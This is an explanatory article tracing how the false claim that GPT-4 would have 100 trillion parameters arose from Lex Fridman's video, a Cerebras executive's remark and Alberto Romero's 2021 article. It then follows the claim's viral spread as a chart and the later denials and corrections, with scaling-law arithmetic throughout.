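# Alberto Romero's "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters" and the spread of the claim

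## Where the 100 trillion figure came from, 2020 to August 2021

In September 2021 the technology writer Alberto Romero published an article on the website Towards Data Science headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". The claim, about OpenAI's next language model, was false. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, social media users spread the claim to millions of people as a chart, and Romero took part of the blame in *GPT-4*, an essay in his AI newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. By the time Romero wrote the 2021 article, the number had been circulating for more than a year as an estimate of the connections in a human brain, and the head of a chip company had applied it to GPT-4 in an interview a few weeks earlier.

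### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers also measure the amount of training text in tokens. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions on real text, and an algorithm works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The number of parameters is a measure of the model's size. It doesn't show how much text the model learned from, and it is only an indirect indication of how well the model works.

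Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, estimated it with a simple rule. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on its way through the network. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

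training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

GPT-3 was remarkable for its size. Between 2018 and early 2020, the largest language models of this type had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and Brown and colleagues observed that each increase had brought improvements. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI made this increase in about fifteen months without changing the design much. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) said that GPT-3 could perform tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, from a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. According to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many observers had expected diminishing returns from such a large increase and were surprised to find none.

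There was also a theory behind the figure. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models at OpenAI and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls along a smooth power-law curve as parameters, text and compute grow. They concluded that the best use of a fixed compute budget was a very large model trained on a fairly modest amount of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents: the ideal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the ideal amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. By that rule, a laboratory with a hundred times more compute should make its model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. On the same curves, each doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by only a few percent, but anyone who took the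 advice seriously in 2020 would have expected the next models to be enormous.

Several participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) were optimistic that the gains from scale would continue in models much larger than GPT-3. In *State of AI Report 2020*, an annual survey of the field, Benaich and Hogarth (2020) forecast the first model with 10 trillion parameters. State of AI (2021) reviewed that forecast a year later. The closest result was Microsoft's demonstration that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, but there was no clear evidence that these would learn better than existing models.

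The growth rate of language models alone made 100 trillion parameters seem close. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview published by the cloud computing company Lambda on 3 June 2020, Chuan Li estimated that the largest language models were growing at least tenfold every year. At that rate, models would grow from GPT-3's size to 100 trillion parameters by early 2023. The largest models announced by the summer of 2021 were much smaller. *Trillions of Parameters* lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1.6 trillion and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 at 1.75 trillion. Both were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each input, so their totals are not directly comparable with that of GPT-3, a dense model that uses all its parameters every time.

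### Fridman's brain-sized model

People saw 100 trillion parameters as a milestone before GPT-3 existed. Barnett (2020) put the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in February of that year. The number probably appealed to people because a common low estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses, the junctions across which one nerve cell passes a signal to another. Parameters play a loosely similar part in an artificial network, as they set how strongly one unit affects the next. In June 2020, Li repeated a point from a comment on the discussion site Hacker News that the brain had roughly 1,000 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters.

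Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host, released a three-and-a-half-minute video called *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* on 1 August (Fridman, 2020). In it, he asked what it would cost to train a language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. He took 100 trillion as the minimum number of synapses and mentioned that the true count could be ten times higher. He called the imaginary model "GPT-4HB", the last two letters presumably standing for "human brain".

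Fridman started with Li's estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, which was not based on what OpenAI paid. Li had divided GPT-3's training compute by the theoretical speed of one Nvidia V100 chip, which gave 355 years, and multiplied that time by the lowest rental price he could find, $1.50 an hour. Fridman then assumed that cost rises in proportion to parameters. A model with 100 trillion parameters would have about 571 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion, so he multiplied $4.6 million by 571 and got $2.6 billion.

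That was the price in 2020. To estimate the cost in later years, he used *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper which found that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given result every 16 months. Four years contain three such halvings, so the cost falls by a factor of eight every four years, to $325 million in 2024, about $40 million in 2028, and about $5 million in 2032, roughly what GPT-3 originally cost.

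The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that cost scales with parameters alone is shakier. It leaves the training text at 300 billion tokens, or one token for every 333 parameters. Even under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, which calls for relatively little text, a model 571 times larger would need about ten times as many tokens, and the 2020 price would then be roughly $27 billion.

The 16-month halving is a separate problem, because it describes the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, not to train a fixed number of parameters. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and found that the amount had dropped 44-fold by 2019. By the six-operations rule, training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes as many operations in 2032 as in 2020.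 Hernandez and Brown said it was unclear how far their trend generalised. If it carried over to language, Fridman's $5 million would buy a model that performed as well as his brain-sized one, quite possibly with far fewer parameters. He also left out cheaper chips, which would have lowered the real cost.

None of this matters much in a short video meant to give a sense of scale, and Fridman was open about most of its limits. He warned in *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* that imitating the brain might take a much larger network than a count of synapses suggests, and that performance improves only along a power law. More important for what followed, he presented a thought experiment and did not forecast OpenAI's plans or claim to know anything about them. His cost figure was not absurd by industry standards either. In *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, Bryan Catanzaro, a research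 head at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it entirely possible that in five years a company could spend a billion dollars on computing time for one language model.

Within a week, the name had caused confusion. On 8 August, infurl (2020), an administrator of the AI Dreams forum, wrote in *Towards GPT-4* that Fridman had estimated the cost of "a hypothetical GPT-4 model". The post dropped "HB" from the name and left out the comparison with the brain. It also put the model at ten times the size of GPT-3, whereas Fridman's was 571 times the size. One forum thread cannot have done much to spread the idea, and there is no evidence that anyone at Cerebras or OpenAI saw it. But it shows that a reader could easily mistake an illustration with "GPT-4" in its name for a statement about GPT-4.

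### Cerebras and the WIRED article

Cerebras Systems, a Californian startup, makes a computer chip the size of a dinner plate by using a whole silicon wafer as one chip, where other manufacturers cut the wafer into many. On 24 August 2021 Cerebras announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. In its press release, the company put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses, described parameters as "synapse equivalents", and promised that a single Cerebras machine, no bigger than a dormitory refrigerator, could support models of more than 120 trillion parameters. In *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI*, Lie (2021), the company's chief hardware architect, wrote that this was approximately the number of synapses in the human brain.

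The claim of 120 trillion parameters was about memory. An ordinary graphics chip holds only a small part of a large model, so engineers must split the model across hundreds of chips. Cerebras instead kept all the parameters in a separate memory unit and sent them to the chip one layer of the network at a time, and the chip sent corrections back. The largest version of the unit held 2.4 petabytes, enough for 120 trillion parameters at the company's allowance of about 20 bytes each. Training that many parameters on enough text may still take an impractical amount of time, and the announcement included no such training run.

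Andrew Feldman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, gave interviews around the launch. He stressed to VentureBeat that the largest models had grown a thousandfold in two years. He also spoke to Will Knight of WIRED for the article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman told Knight. "That won't be ready for several years." GPT-4 does not appear in the press release, Lie's post or the VentureBeat interview. In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero recalled Knight's article as the first public source for the figure.

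Readers had reasons to believe Feldman. He said his company had talked to engineers at OpenAI, which was a plausible customer for very large machines. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and by then its chief executive, had invested in Cerebras. The figure also fitted what many people thought about scaling. Still, a careful reader of Knight's article had grounds to doubt the figure without inside knowledge.

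The figure was hearsay. Feldman did not work at OpenAI, and he did not say which engineers had given him the number or whether they had described a plan, a hope or a guess. A member of OpenAI's user forum made this point in the thread *Rumor*, noting that the source was someone from Cerebras and that the figure might be a misunderstanding or speculation. Feldman also gave the number as "about" 100 trillion and said the model was "several years" away, so its size could hardly have been settled. He may have had a later model in mind, a possibility that Romero raised afterwards.

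Feldman also had a commercial interest in the figure. His new product could hold 120 trillion parameters, while the largest models had fewer than two trillion. Mike Demler, a chip analyst whom Knight interviewed, thought the technology made sense only for training the very largest models and was unsure how big that market would be. A GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters would have been evidence of such a market. The number also exactly matched the one in the brain comparison Cerebras used in its publicity. Feldman may have repeated in good faith something he had heard, but the number was the one that suited Cerebras best, which was reason enough for a reader to ask for a second source.

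Feldman said Cerebras had tested its system with "synthetic parameters", stand-in numbers that fill the memory without belonging to a working model. It had not trained a model of that size because "there is no model yet". Demler added that Cerebras had published no benchmark results. The article also slightly understates GPT-3's size, giving it around 160 billion parameters when OpenAI had published the figure of 175 billion more than a year before.

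Knight also quoted Altman, the only person in the article in a position to know whether the figure was right, but Altman did not confirm it. He said that OpenAI could "make much more progress on current hardware", though better hardware from Cerebras would be welcome. This suggests that OpenAI's next model did not depend on Cerebras's new machine. Asked whether a GPT a hundred times larger would necessarily be smarter, Altman said it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic". A model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would have had 17.5 trillion parameters, less than a fifth of Feldman's figure.

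## Romero's article and his corrections, September 2021 to November 2022

Alberto Romero writes about AI for general readers and calls himself an "AI journalist-analyst-blogger". In 2021 he was publishing on Medium, a site open to any writer, and in Towards Data Science, which takes outside contributions. He recalled in The Algorithmic Bridge that as soon as he read Knight's WIRED article, with Feldman's remark about GPT-4, he knew he was looking at "a banger". He published his own article within weeks.

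### The article and its wording

Romero began *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2021) with OpenAI's belief in scale. The company's stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI that can do anything a human can do. He wrote that nobody knew how to build one and that some experts doubted bigger networks would help. He quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought focusing on raw computing power "misses the point entirely". But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told the Financial Times that "the most benefits will go to whoever has the biggest computer".

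Romero then went through OpenAI's models in order of size, up to GPT-3, whose abilities had surprised most people and strengthened the company's conviction. This history made Feldman's figure look like the obvious next step, because a company that expects the biggest computer to win would want a model hundreds of times larger. But the history contained no information about GPT-4, and the only evidence for 100 trillion parameters was still one remark by Feldman, the head of a chip company.

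Romero quoted Feldman's remark word for word, but his own wording was firmer. In the headline, he changed Feldman's "will be about 100 trillion parameters" to "Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters" and added "500x the Size of GPT-3". In the text, he changed "several years" to "a few years". He later wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that dropping "about" had invited readers to take the number as settled, and that changing "several" to "few" was a slight exaggeration.

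The headline also omitted "From talking to OpenAI", which probably did more harm than omitting "about". A model with 90 trillion parameters would have been just as astonishing as one with 100 trillion, but readers who knew that an outsider was passing on something he had heard from OpenAI would have had a reason to wait for confirmation.

Romero wrote later that the article had felt like "a scoop (kind of)". He had no way to check Feldman's statement and took it at face value. The article reached about 100,000 views on Medium, mostly from people who found it through Google.

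### Altman's denial and the order of events

Altman rejected the figure at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) invited members of the discussion site LessWrong to question him there on 5 September 2021. About 250 people attended, and one asked about Feldman's remark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news report on the session, Altman replied that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to use far more computing power, with most of the improvement coming from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning.

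Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that Altman denied the rumour "soon after" the article appeared. But a blog that republished the article's opening in November 2022 dates the original to 11 September 2021, six days after the meetup. If that date is right, Altman denied the claim before Romero published the article.

One fairly innocent explanation for the discrepancy is that Romero may have learned of the denial only after publishing and later remembered the events in the order he heard of them. He wrote that Altman had asked participants to be discreet and that he himself had kept silent, which could mean that he attended or only that he respected the request when he learned of it. The blog's date could also be wrong, though it is specific and nothing else contradicts it. In either case, the claim and the denial were only a few days apart, and Romero did not correct the article until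 the following spring.

### Why few people heard the denial

Altman had agreed to speak on condition that nobody recorded or transcribed the session, but one attendee took notes and posted them on LessWrong. This person had missed an earlier session with Altman, had found no way to learn what he said, and wanted to spare others the same trouble. The notes consisted of about thirty short points, with a warning that they were incomplete and might contain errors.

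Readers welcomed the notes at first. Then another attendee objected that they badly misrepresented Altman, mainly by stripping his answers of context and hedging. As an example, the attendee cited a line saying roughly that GPT-5 might pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, but that the effort was probably not worthwhile. The attendee remembered Altman saying that OpenAI could probably do this with a lot of work and did not plan to try. The note-taker saw little difference between the two versions and asked for specific corrections. The dispute gave people a reason to distrust the notes as a whole, although it did not concern GPT-4's size.

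People also argued over whether anyone should have published notes at all. Some attendees understood the session to be off the record, while others remembered only a ban on recordings and transcripts. As readers from other sites began to arrive, LessWrong's moderators consulted someone close to Altman and took the notes down. Altman then confirmed that he preferred this, and the note-taker accepted the decision. Some members suggested that people should still be free to discuss what they had learned, as long as they did not publicise it under Altman's name.

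Altman's denial was therefore harder to cite than Feldman's claim, which a well-known magazine had attributed to him by name. Anyone who wanted to dispute the claim had to rely on memory, a missing web page or a second-hand news report. The Decoder reported both Feldman's figure and Altman's answer, but it explained where its information came from and warned readers not to treat it as an official announcement.

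The full title of the thread *Rumor* on OpenAI's user forum described GPT-4 as "500x larger, available in a few years". This is closer to Romero's wording than to Feldman's, so the person who started the thread had probably read Romero. This user wrote that if the news was true, superhuman intelligence might be only a few years away. Another user remembered Altman saying that the next version would have the same number of parameters as GPT-3, but could not find the link. Someone later replied with a link to the LessWrong notes and said that the site seemed to be having problems. More likely, the moderators had already removed the page.

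The user who started the thread then found a news report of the meetup and pasted in part of it, which said that GPT-4 would be no bigger than GPT-3. The user called the information conflicting and wondered whether Feldman had been "spilling some secret beans". The denial had also changed in the retelling, from "not much larger" than GPT-3 in The Decoder to "no bigger" and "the same". Romero had similarly left Feldman's "about" out of his headline.

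The claim then reached a more specialised readership through The Batch, a newsletter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Trillions of Parameters*, an item in the newsletter's review of 2021, ended with rumours that GPT-3's successor would have "a server-melting 100 trillion parameters". The item was right to describe Feldman's figure as a rumour, but it omitted Altman's denial from about three months earlier.

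### The article of April 2022

Romero corrected himself in *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here’s What We Know About It* (2022), also on Towards Data Science. He wrote that Altman had said "for sure" that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. He said he had kept quiet because Altman had asked participants to be discreet, and that seven months seemed a reasonable time to wait.

Romero's reason is a respectable one for not quoting Altman, but a weaker one for leaving the 2021 article as it was. He could have softened the headline, or added that the figure came second-hand from a chip company, without disclosing anything from the meetup. News sites had also reported the denial by then. He now described the 100-trillion claim as something he had "hypothesized", which is too mild a word for a headline that stated it as fact.

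Romero made new predictions in the rest of the article. He expected GPT-4 to have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, the sizes of GPT-3 and of Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind. The range was his own estimate, since Altman had said only that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. To support it, Romero cited recent evidence that size was a poor guide to quality. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Nvidia and Microsoft, had 530 billion parameters, yet several smaller models outperformed it. Microsoft and OpenAI had also found a way to choose a large model's training settings by testing them on a small model instead. With better settings, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters performed about as well as the original version with 13 billion.

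He also predicted that GPT-4 would handle only text, which he attributed to Altman, and that it would be a dense model like GPT-3, which was his own inference. The alternative, a mixture of experts, divides part of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router chooses one or a few of them to process each token. The computation per token therefore depends on the parameters in use, so the total number of parameters can grow very large without a matching rise in computation. *Trillions of Parameters* reports that Google's best Switch Transformer made predictions about 66 percent faster than a model with one-thirtieth as many parameters.

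Romero expected GPT-4 to be dense because OpenAI's earlier models had all been dense and because a model not much larger than GPT-3 would have little need for experts. The second reason depended entirely on his size estimate, so an error in that estimate would undermine both predictions. GPT-4 in fact accepted images, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* relayed a report from eight anonymous sources that it had about a trillion parameters, well outside his range.

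Romero had promised to make clear which of his statements were guesses and which were certain, and he mostly did so in the body of the article, but not in his headings. The heading "GPT-4 will be a dense model" is as unqualified as the 2021 headline, although the paragraph beneath it only calls the idea "reasonable to expect".

### What 100 trillion parameters would have required

The April article also described a DeepMind result that made the 100-trillion claim much harder to believe. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most new compute on a larger model. Under their advice, a laboratory with a hundred times more compute would make its model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. A few weeks before the article, DeepMind concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so the same laboratory should increase each tenfold.

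DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter. By the six-operations rule, the two used similar amounts of training compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of language tests. The largest models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

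The ratio of 20 to 1 became a common rule of thumb. The newsletter *The Memo* (2023), for example, used it to work out that a model with a trillion parameters called for 20 trillion tokens. Applied to the 100-trillion claim, it gives

tokens = 20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵

training compute ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is 2 quadrillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Training would take nearly 4 million times GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The result depends heavily on how much training text one assumes. The costs below use Li's 2020 estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and don't account for cheaper chips.

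| Assumption about training text | Tokens | Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Cost at Li's 2020 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text as GPT-3, as in Fridman's video | 300 billion | 571 times | $2.6 billion |
| Rule of Kaplan and colleagues | about 3 trillion | about 6,000 times | about $27 billion |
| Chinchilla result | 2,000 trillion | about 3.8 million times | about $18 trillion |

Even given the Chinchilla result, a laboratory could build a model with 100 trillion parameters and train it on much less text than the 20-to-1 rule calls for, but a smaller model trained on more text would be better for the same money. With 571 times GPT-3's training compute, OpenAI could have trained 100 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, the best use of that compute would be a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 24 trillion tokens, so OpenAI would have had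 little reason to build one eighty times larger.

A better defence of the claim is that GPT-4 might have been a mixture of experts. If such a model had 100 trillion parameters but used only one trillion for each token, and OpenAI trained it on 20 tokens for each of those one trillion, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 380 times as much as GPT-3. This would have been expensive but conceivable, though the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models and may not apply as well to a mixture of experts. The comparison with GPT-3 would also have lost most of its meaning, since "500 times the size" suggests 500 times as much work on every token, and this model would do about six times as much.

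DeepMind had not yet published the Chinchilla result when Romero wrote his article in September 2021, so the result doesn't count against his judgement. On the evidence available then, training very large models on modest amounts of text looked sensible. People who repeated the claim later are easier to fault, because by April 2022 a single popular article contained the denial, the Chinchilla result and the reasons for expecting a smaller model.

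Some writers kept repeating the claim. In 2022, Analytics Insight wrote that GPT-4 would be "five hundred times larger than GPT-3" and would have as many synapses as the human brain. It attributed the figure to unnamed "reports" and described the model as "trained on 100 trillion machine learning parameters". Laboratories train models on text, so the writer had apparently confused the size of the model with the amount of training text, which DeepMind's result had just shown to be worth distinguishing.

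### The disclaimer and the November article

Romero also added a notice to the 2021 article that began "IMPORTANT: This article is outdated" and linked to his newer one. He left the headline unchanged. Since most of the article's readers came from Google, many people must have seen the headline in search results without the notice. "Outdated" was also a gentle description, because it suggests that the claim was sound when he wrote it and that OpenAI's plans later changed. Altman did not indicate any such change in his answer at the meetup.

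The notice did little to keep the original claim from being repeated. On 1 November 2022, more than six months after Romero's correction, the blog that supplies the date of 11 September 2021 republished his headline and opening paragraphs unchanged, with a link to the rest but without the notice.

By early 2023 the April article, which contained the correction, had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original. The correction's placement probably made it less effective. It was one sentence in the third paragraph of a long set of predictions, under a headline that did not mention 100 trillion parameters. The original claim was the article's headline, so people could repeat it without opening the article.

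OpenAI published almost nothing about GPT-4 in these months. Fortune (2023) later reported that people in the field had known for at least a year that the company was working on the model, and that there had been "wild speculation" about what it would be. On 11 November 2022, Romero reported in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* that several sources had told him GPT-4 was almost ready and that OpenAI would release it between December and February. This time he labelled his information as rumour in the headline. He also rejected the 100-trillion claim again, and changed the notice on the 2021 article to link to the new piece.

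One reader of the November article complained that "you spend a lot of time building up the hype before deflating it". Romero partly disagreed, arguing that a writer who wants to correct exaggerated ideas about AI has to reach the people who hold them, and that critics who dismiss other people's excitement or fear rarely reach them. Around this time he began to see arguments about GPT-4 on social media. Some users insisted that its enormous size was confirmed. Others replied that the number had been debunked and that GPT-4 would be about as large as GPT-3.

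## The chart, Altman's dismissal and Romero's apology, late 2022 to early 2023

The 100-trillion claim soon reached a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many people who had never followed AI now wanted to know what OpenAI would do next, and many of them learned about GPT-4 from a chart. Users posted several versions of it on Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit, all showing a dot for GPT-3, labelled 175 billion parameters, next to a huge circle for GPT-4, labelled 100 trillion. Two of the tweets, which Romero reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge, had 5 million views between them.

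### The posts and their dates

The earliest post with a known date is a tweet of 11 January 2023 by the software entrepreneur Simon Høiberg, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Høiberg wrote that GPT-4 would launch soon and "will make ChatGPT look like a toy". He put the two parameter counts on separate lines, predicted something "absolutely mindblowing" and gave no source for the numbers. Another poster introduced the chart with "this is a frightening visual for me". Romero noticed that most of these posts had a striking picture, an emotional opening line, a confident tone and no references.

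The chart is older than Høiberg's tweet, but nobody seems to know by how much. The Decoder wrote in January that the image had been circulating "for months", while its *GPT-4 only launches when it is safe and responsible to do so*, from about the same time, described the rumours of 100 trillion parameters as only "weeks" old. Romero first wrote that he had come across such a chart long before ChatGPT's release, but later in the same essay he placed the charts after his own article of 11 November 2022, which would make them at most 19 days older than ChatGPT. These are all recollections, and they agree only that some version was probably circulating by November.

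ChatGPT brought the chart a new audience. The chatbot gained more than a million users within a few days, according to Tech Monitor, and posters began to use GPT-3's figure as a stand-in for ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version called GPT-3.5. Before December, readers needed some idea of what GPT-3 was to find the comparison interesting, but now anyone who had tried ChatGPT and liked it could look at the dot and the circle and imagine the difference. Romero was surprised that the chart spread furthest just when it was easiest to find out that the number was wrong.

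### What the circles measured

The chart could have misled people even if its numbers had been right. A circle's area grows with the square of its diameter, so a designer who wants the areas to match the 571-fold difference in parameters needs a GPT-4 circle only about 24 times as wide as the GPT-3 dot:

√571 ≈ 24

A dot 5 millimetres wide would then go with a circle 12 centimetres wide. A designer who made the circle 571 times as wide would give it about 327,000 times the area. If that circle filled a phone screen a thousand pixels across, the dot would be less than two pixels wide. Few viewers would work out which method the designer had used. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate ratios between areas, so a correctly drawn version may have looked less extreme than the numbers.

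A bigger problem is that people took the circles to represent ability. In *GPT 4 - hype vs reality*, a YouTube video about the rumours, the narrator began with the idea that GPT-4 would dwarf the ability of its predecessor, "just like you can see in this graph". The chart contained no information about ability. The research that had encouraged people to expect very large models did not support such a reading either. On the curves of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.076, provided that text and computing power don't hold the model back. For a model 571 times larger, that gives

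571^(−0.076) ≈ 0.62

or a loss about 38 percent lower. A fall of that size might well have brought impressive new abilities, since modest improvements in loss had done so before, but nobody could have read them off the area of a circle.

DeepMind's Chinchilla was a better model than GPT-3, but on a chart of this kind its circle would have two-fifths the area of GPT-3's.

### Readers who doubted it

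Some people were sceptical as soon as they saw the chart. Probably around the turn of the year, a user posted it on a forum for developers who use OpenAI's models and asked whether it was real. The first person to reply had heard the same rumour but didn't believe it, mainly because of the cost of training and running such a model, and asked whether customers would pay between $1 and $10 for a single answer. This person also expected such a large model to be undertrained and perform badly, and thought one trillion parameters was more reasonable, which was close to the size journalists later reported.

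Another developer explained the problem with an example from statistics. Suppose someone adds random noise to points on a straight line. Fitting a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, will recover the pattern fairly well. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass closer to the points, but it does so by following the noise, so it does worse on new points from the same source. The developer argued that a model with 100 trillion parameters would similarly need much more training text than was available, and guessed that OpenAI might reach that size with GPT-6, GPT-7 or GPT-8.

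The analogy is imperfect because laboratories typically showed a large language model most of its training text only about once, so the model had less opportunity to fit the noise than the ten-number curve has. The usual result of too little text was wasted computing power. But the developer was right that models with more parameters should be trained on more text, as DeepMind had found, and didn't need inside knowledge of OpenAI to see this.

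Technical knowledge did not always lead people to doubt the claim. On a forum for people studying machine learning, a user shared the chart from a LinkedIn post and called it amazing. Someone replied that, at four bytes per parameter, the model's parameters alone would take up 400 terabytes. The arithmetic is correct and could have been a reason to ask where the 100 trillion figure came from, but the person concluded instead that the performance had better be amazing to justify the expense.

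### Altman's interview with StrictlyVC

Altman dismissed the chart in January 2023, when Connie Loizos, TechCrunch's Silicon Valley editor, interviewed him on stage at an event organised by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. In *That Microsoft deal isn’t exclusive, video is coming, and more from OpenAI*, Loizos (2023) wrote on 17 January that they had spoken "late last week", so the interview took place on about 12 or 13 January, a day or two after Høiberg's tweet.

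Loizos said she had seen a picture comparing GPT-3.5 with what people expected of GPT-4, and Altman said he had seen it on Twitter. She asked if it was accurate, and he said no. His best-known description of the chart, "complete bullshit", comes from *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, a report in The Verge. The phrase does not appear in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, a machine transcript of the recording, which gives his answer as "No". Automatic transcription can drop words, especially when two people talk at once, so this is weak evidence against The Verge. Futurism also printed the phrase, but may have taken it from The Verge's report, which it linked to.

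He then called the rumours about GPT-4 "a ridiculous thing" and said they had been going on at this volume for six months. "People are begging to be disappointed and they will be," he said, because they expected artificial general intelligence and OpenAI did not have it. Later in the interview, he said he would have expected ChatGPT to attract about a tenth of the hype and users it did. He thought less hype would probably be better, since such systems look remarkable in a first demonstration but show their weaknesses after a hundred uses.

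Altman also said he didn't know where the rumours came from. But he knew of one source for the 100 trillion figure, because someone at the September 2021 meetup had asked him about Feldman's remark. If he had mentioned it on stage, journalists could have reported that the number came from the head of a chip company, and readers could have judged it accordingly.

Altman did not give the correct number either. Tech Monitor reported that he declined to discuss the model's scale, its release date or what it would look like. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep such details private, but this left people who wanted to correct the chart with nothing to replace its large circle. They could say only that 100 trillion was wrong, and a reader might still suppose that the real number was 50 trillion.

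Futurism suggested that Altman might be shrewdly playing down expectations to avoid controversy. He had an obvious interest in doing so, since a product expected to be 500 times better is bound to disappoint. Kahn (2023), in a Fortune article on GPT-4's release, likewise linked Altman's comments to the surge of hype that followed ChatGPT. A wish to lower expectations may explain his tone, but it doesn't explain the denial well, because he had said much the same about GPT-4's size sixteen months earlier, when few people outside the field were paying attention. He also wasn't consistently modest. In the same interview as the denial, he said the best outcome from AI was "so unbelievably good" that anyone who described it would sound crazy.

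On 20 January, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, posted a parody of the chart on Twitter. It showed that the company's senior researchers regarded the claim as a joke, but it was most useful to people who already knew what was wrong with the original.

### The belief behind the chart

In March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Jacob Stern mocked enthusiasts in The Atlantic for celebrating a model they had never seen, but he mainly criticised the assumption behind the chart, that more parameters always produce more intelligence. He quoted Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who said language models had not improved nearly as much as one might hope and doubted that "any amount of feasible scaling" would fix their problems. Stern added that a system trained only on language might never match human intelligence, which could also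 require images, sound or a body that can act on the world.

Stern was right to separate the false number from the belief that made people want to repeat it, because a reader could accept Altman's correction and still think that GPT-4's quality would depend on its size alone. But Stern was too sceptical about scale. GPT-4 came out within days of his article and was clearly better than its predecessor. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI researcher, told Kahn that the model's greater size and more training data seemed to account for part of its better accuracy. Other researchers at the company credited months of further training with human feedback.

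### Romero's essay

Romero responded to the chart twice in January. One response was in *What You May Have Missed #14*, an edition of his weekly column in The Algorithmic Bridge that probably came out on Sunday 15 January. He wrote that it was acceptable to share rumours if they were labelled as rumours, but "reprehensible" to post unverifiable information in an authoritative tone without references. He added in brackets that he felt "partly responsible".

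He made that admission the subject of a full essay, *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*. He probably wrote it on or after 11 January, because he quoted the line about ChatGPT looking like a toy. He didn't mention Altman's dismissal of the chart, which would have been his best evidence, so he may have finished the essay before he heard about it. But he knew of the interview by about 15 January, when he quoted Altman's remarks on the release date in his column and left out the exchange about the chart. He could have left it out of the essay too.

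Romero opened the essay with "I'm responsible", which he soon qualified with "at least in part". He argued that his September 2021 article was the only source for the number apart from WIRED, and that he was therefore partly to blame for the charts. He accepted that he had trusted Feldman too readily and had made the claim sound firmer than it was. In his defence, he said that the figure was the newest information available and that he had not yet worked out how to write about speculation. He thought others would eventually have repeated Feldman's claim and that he "just happened to do it first".

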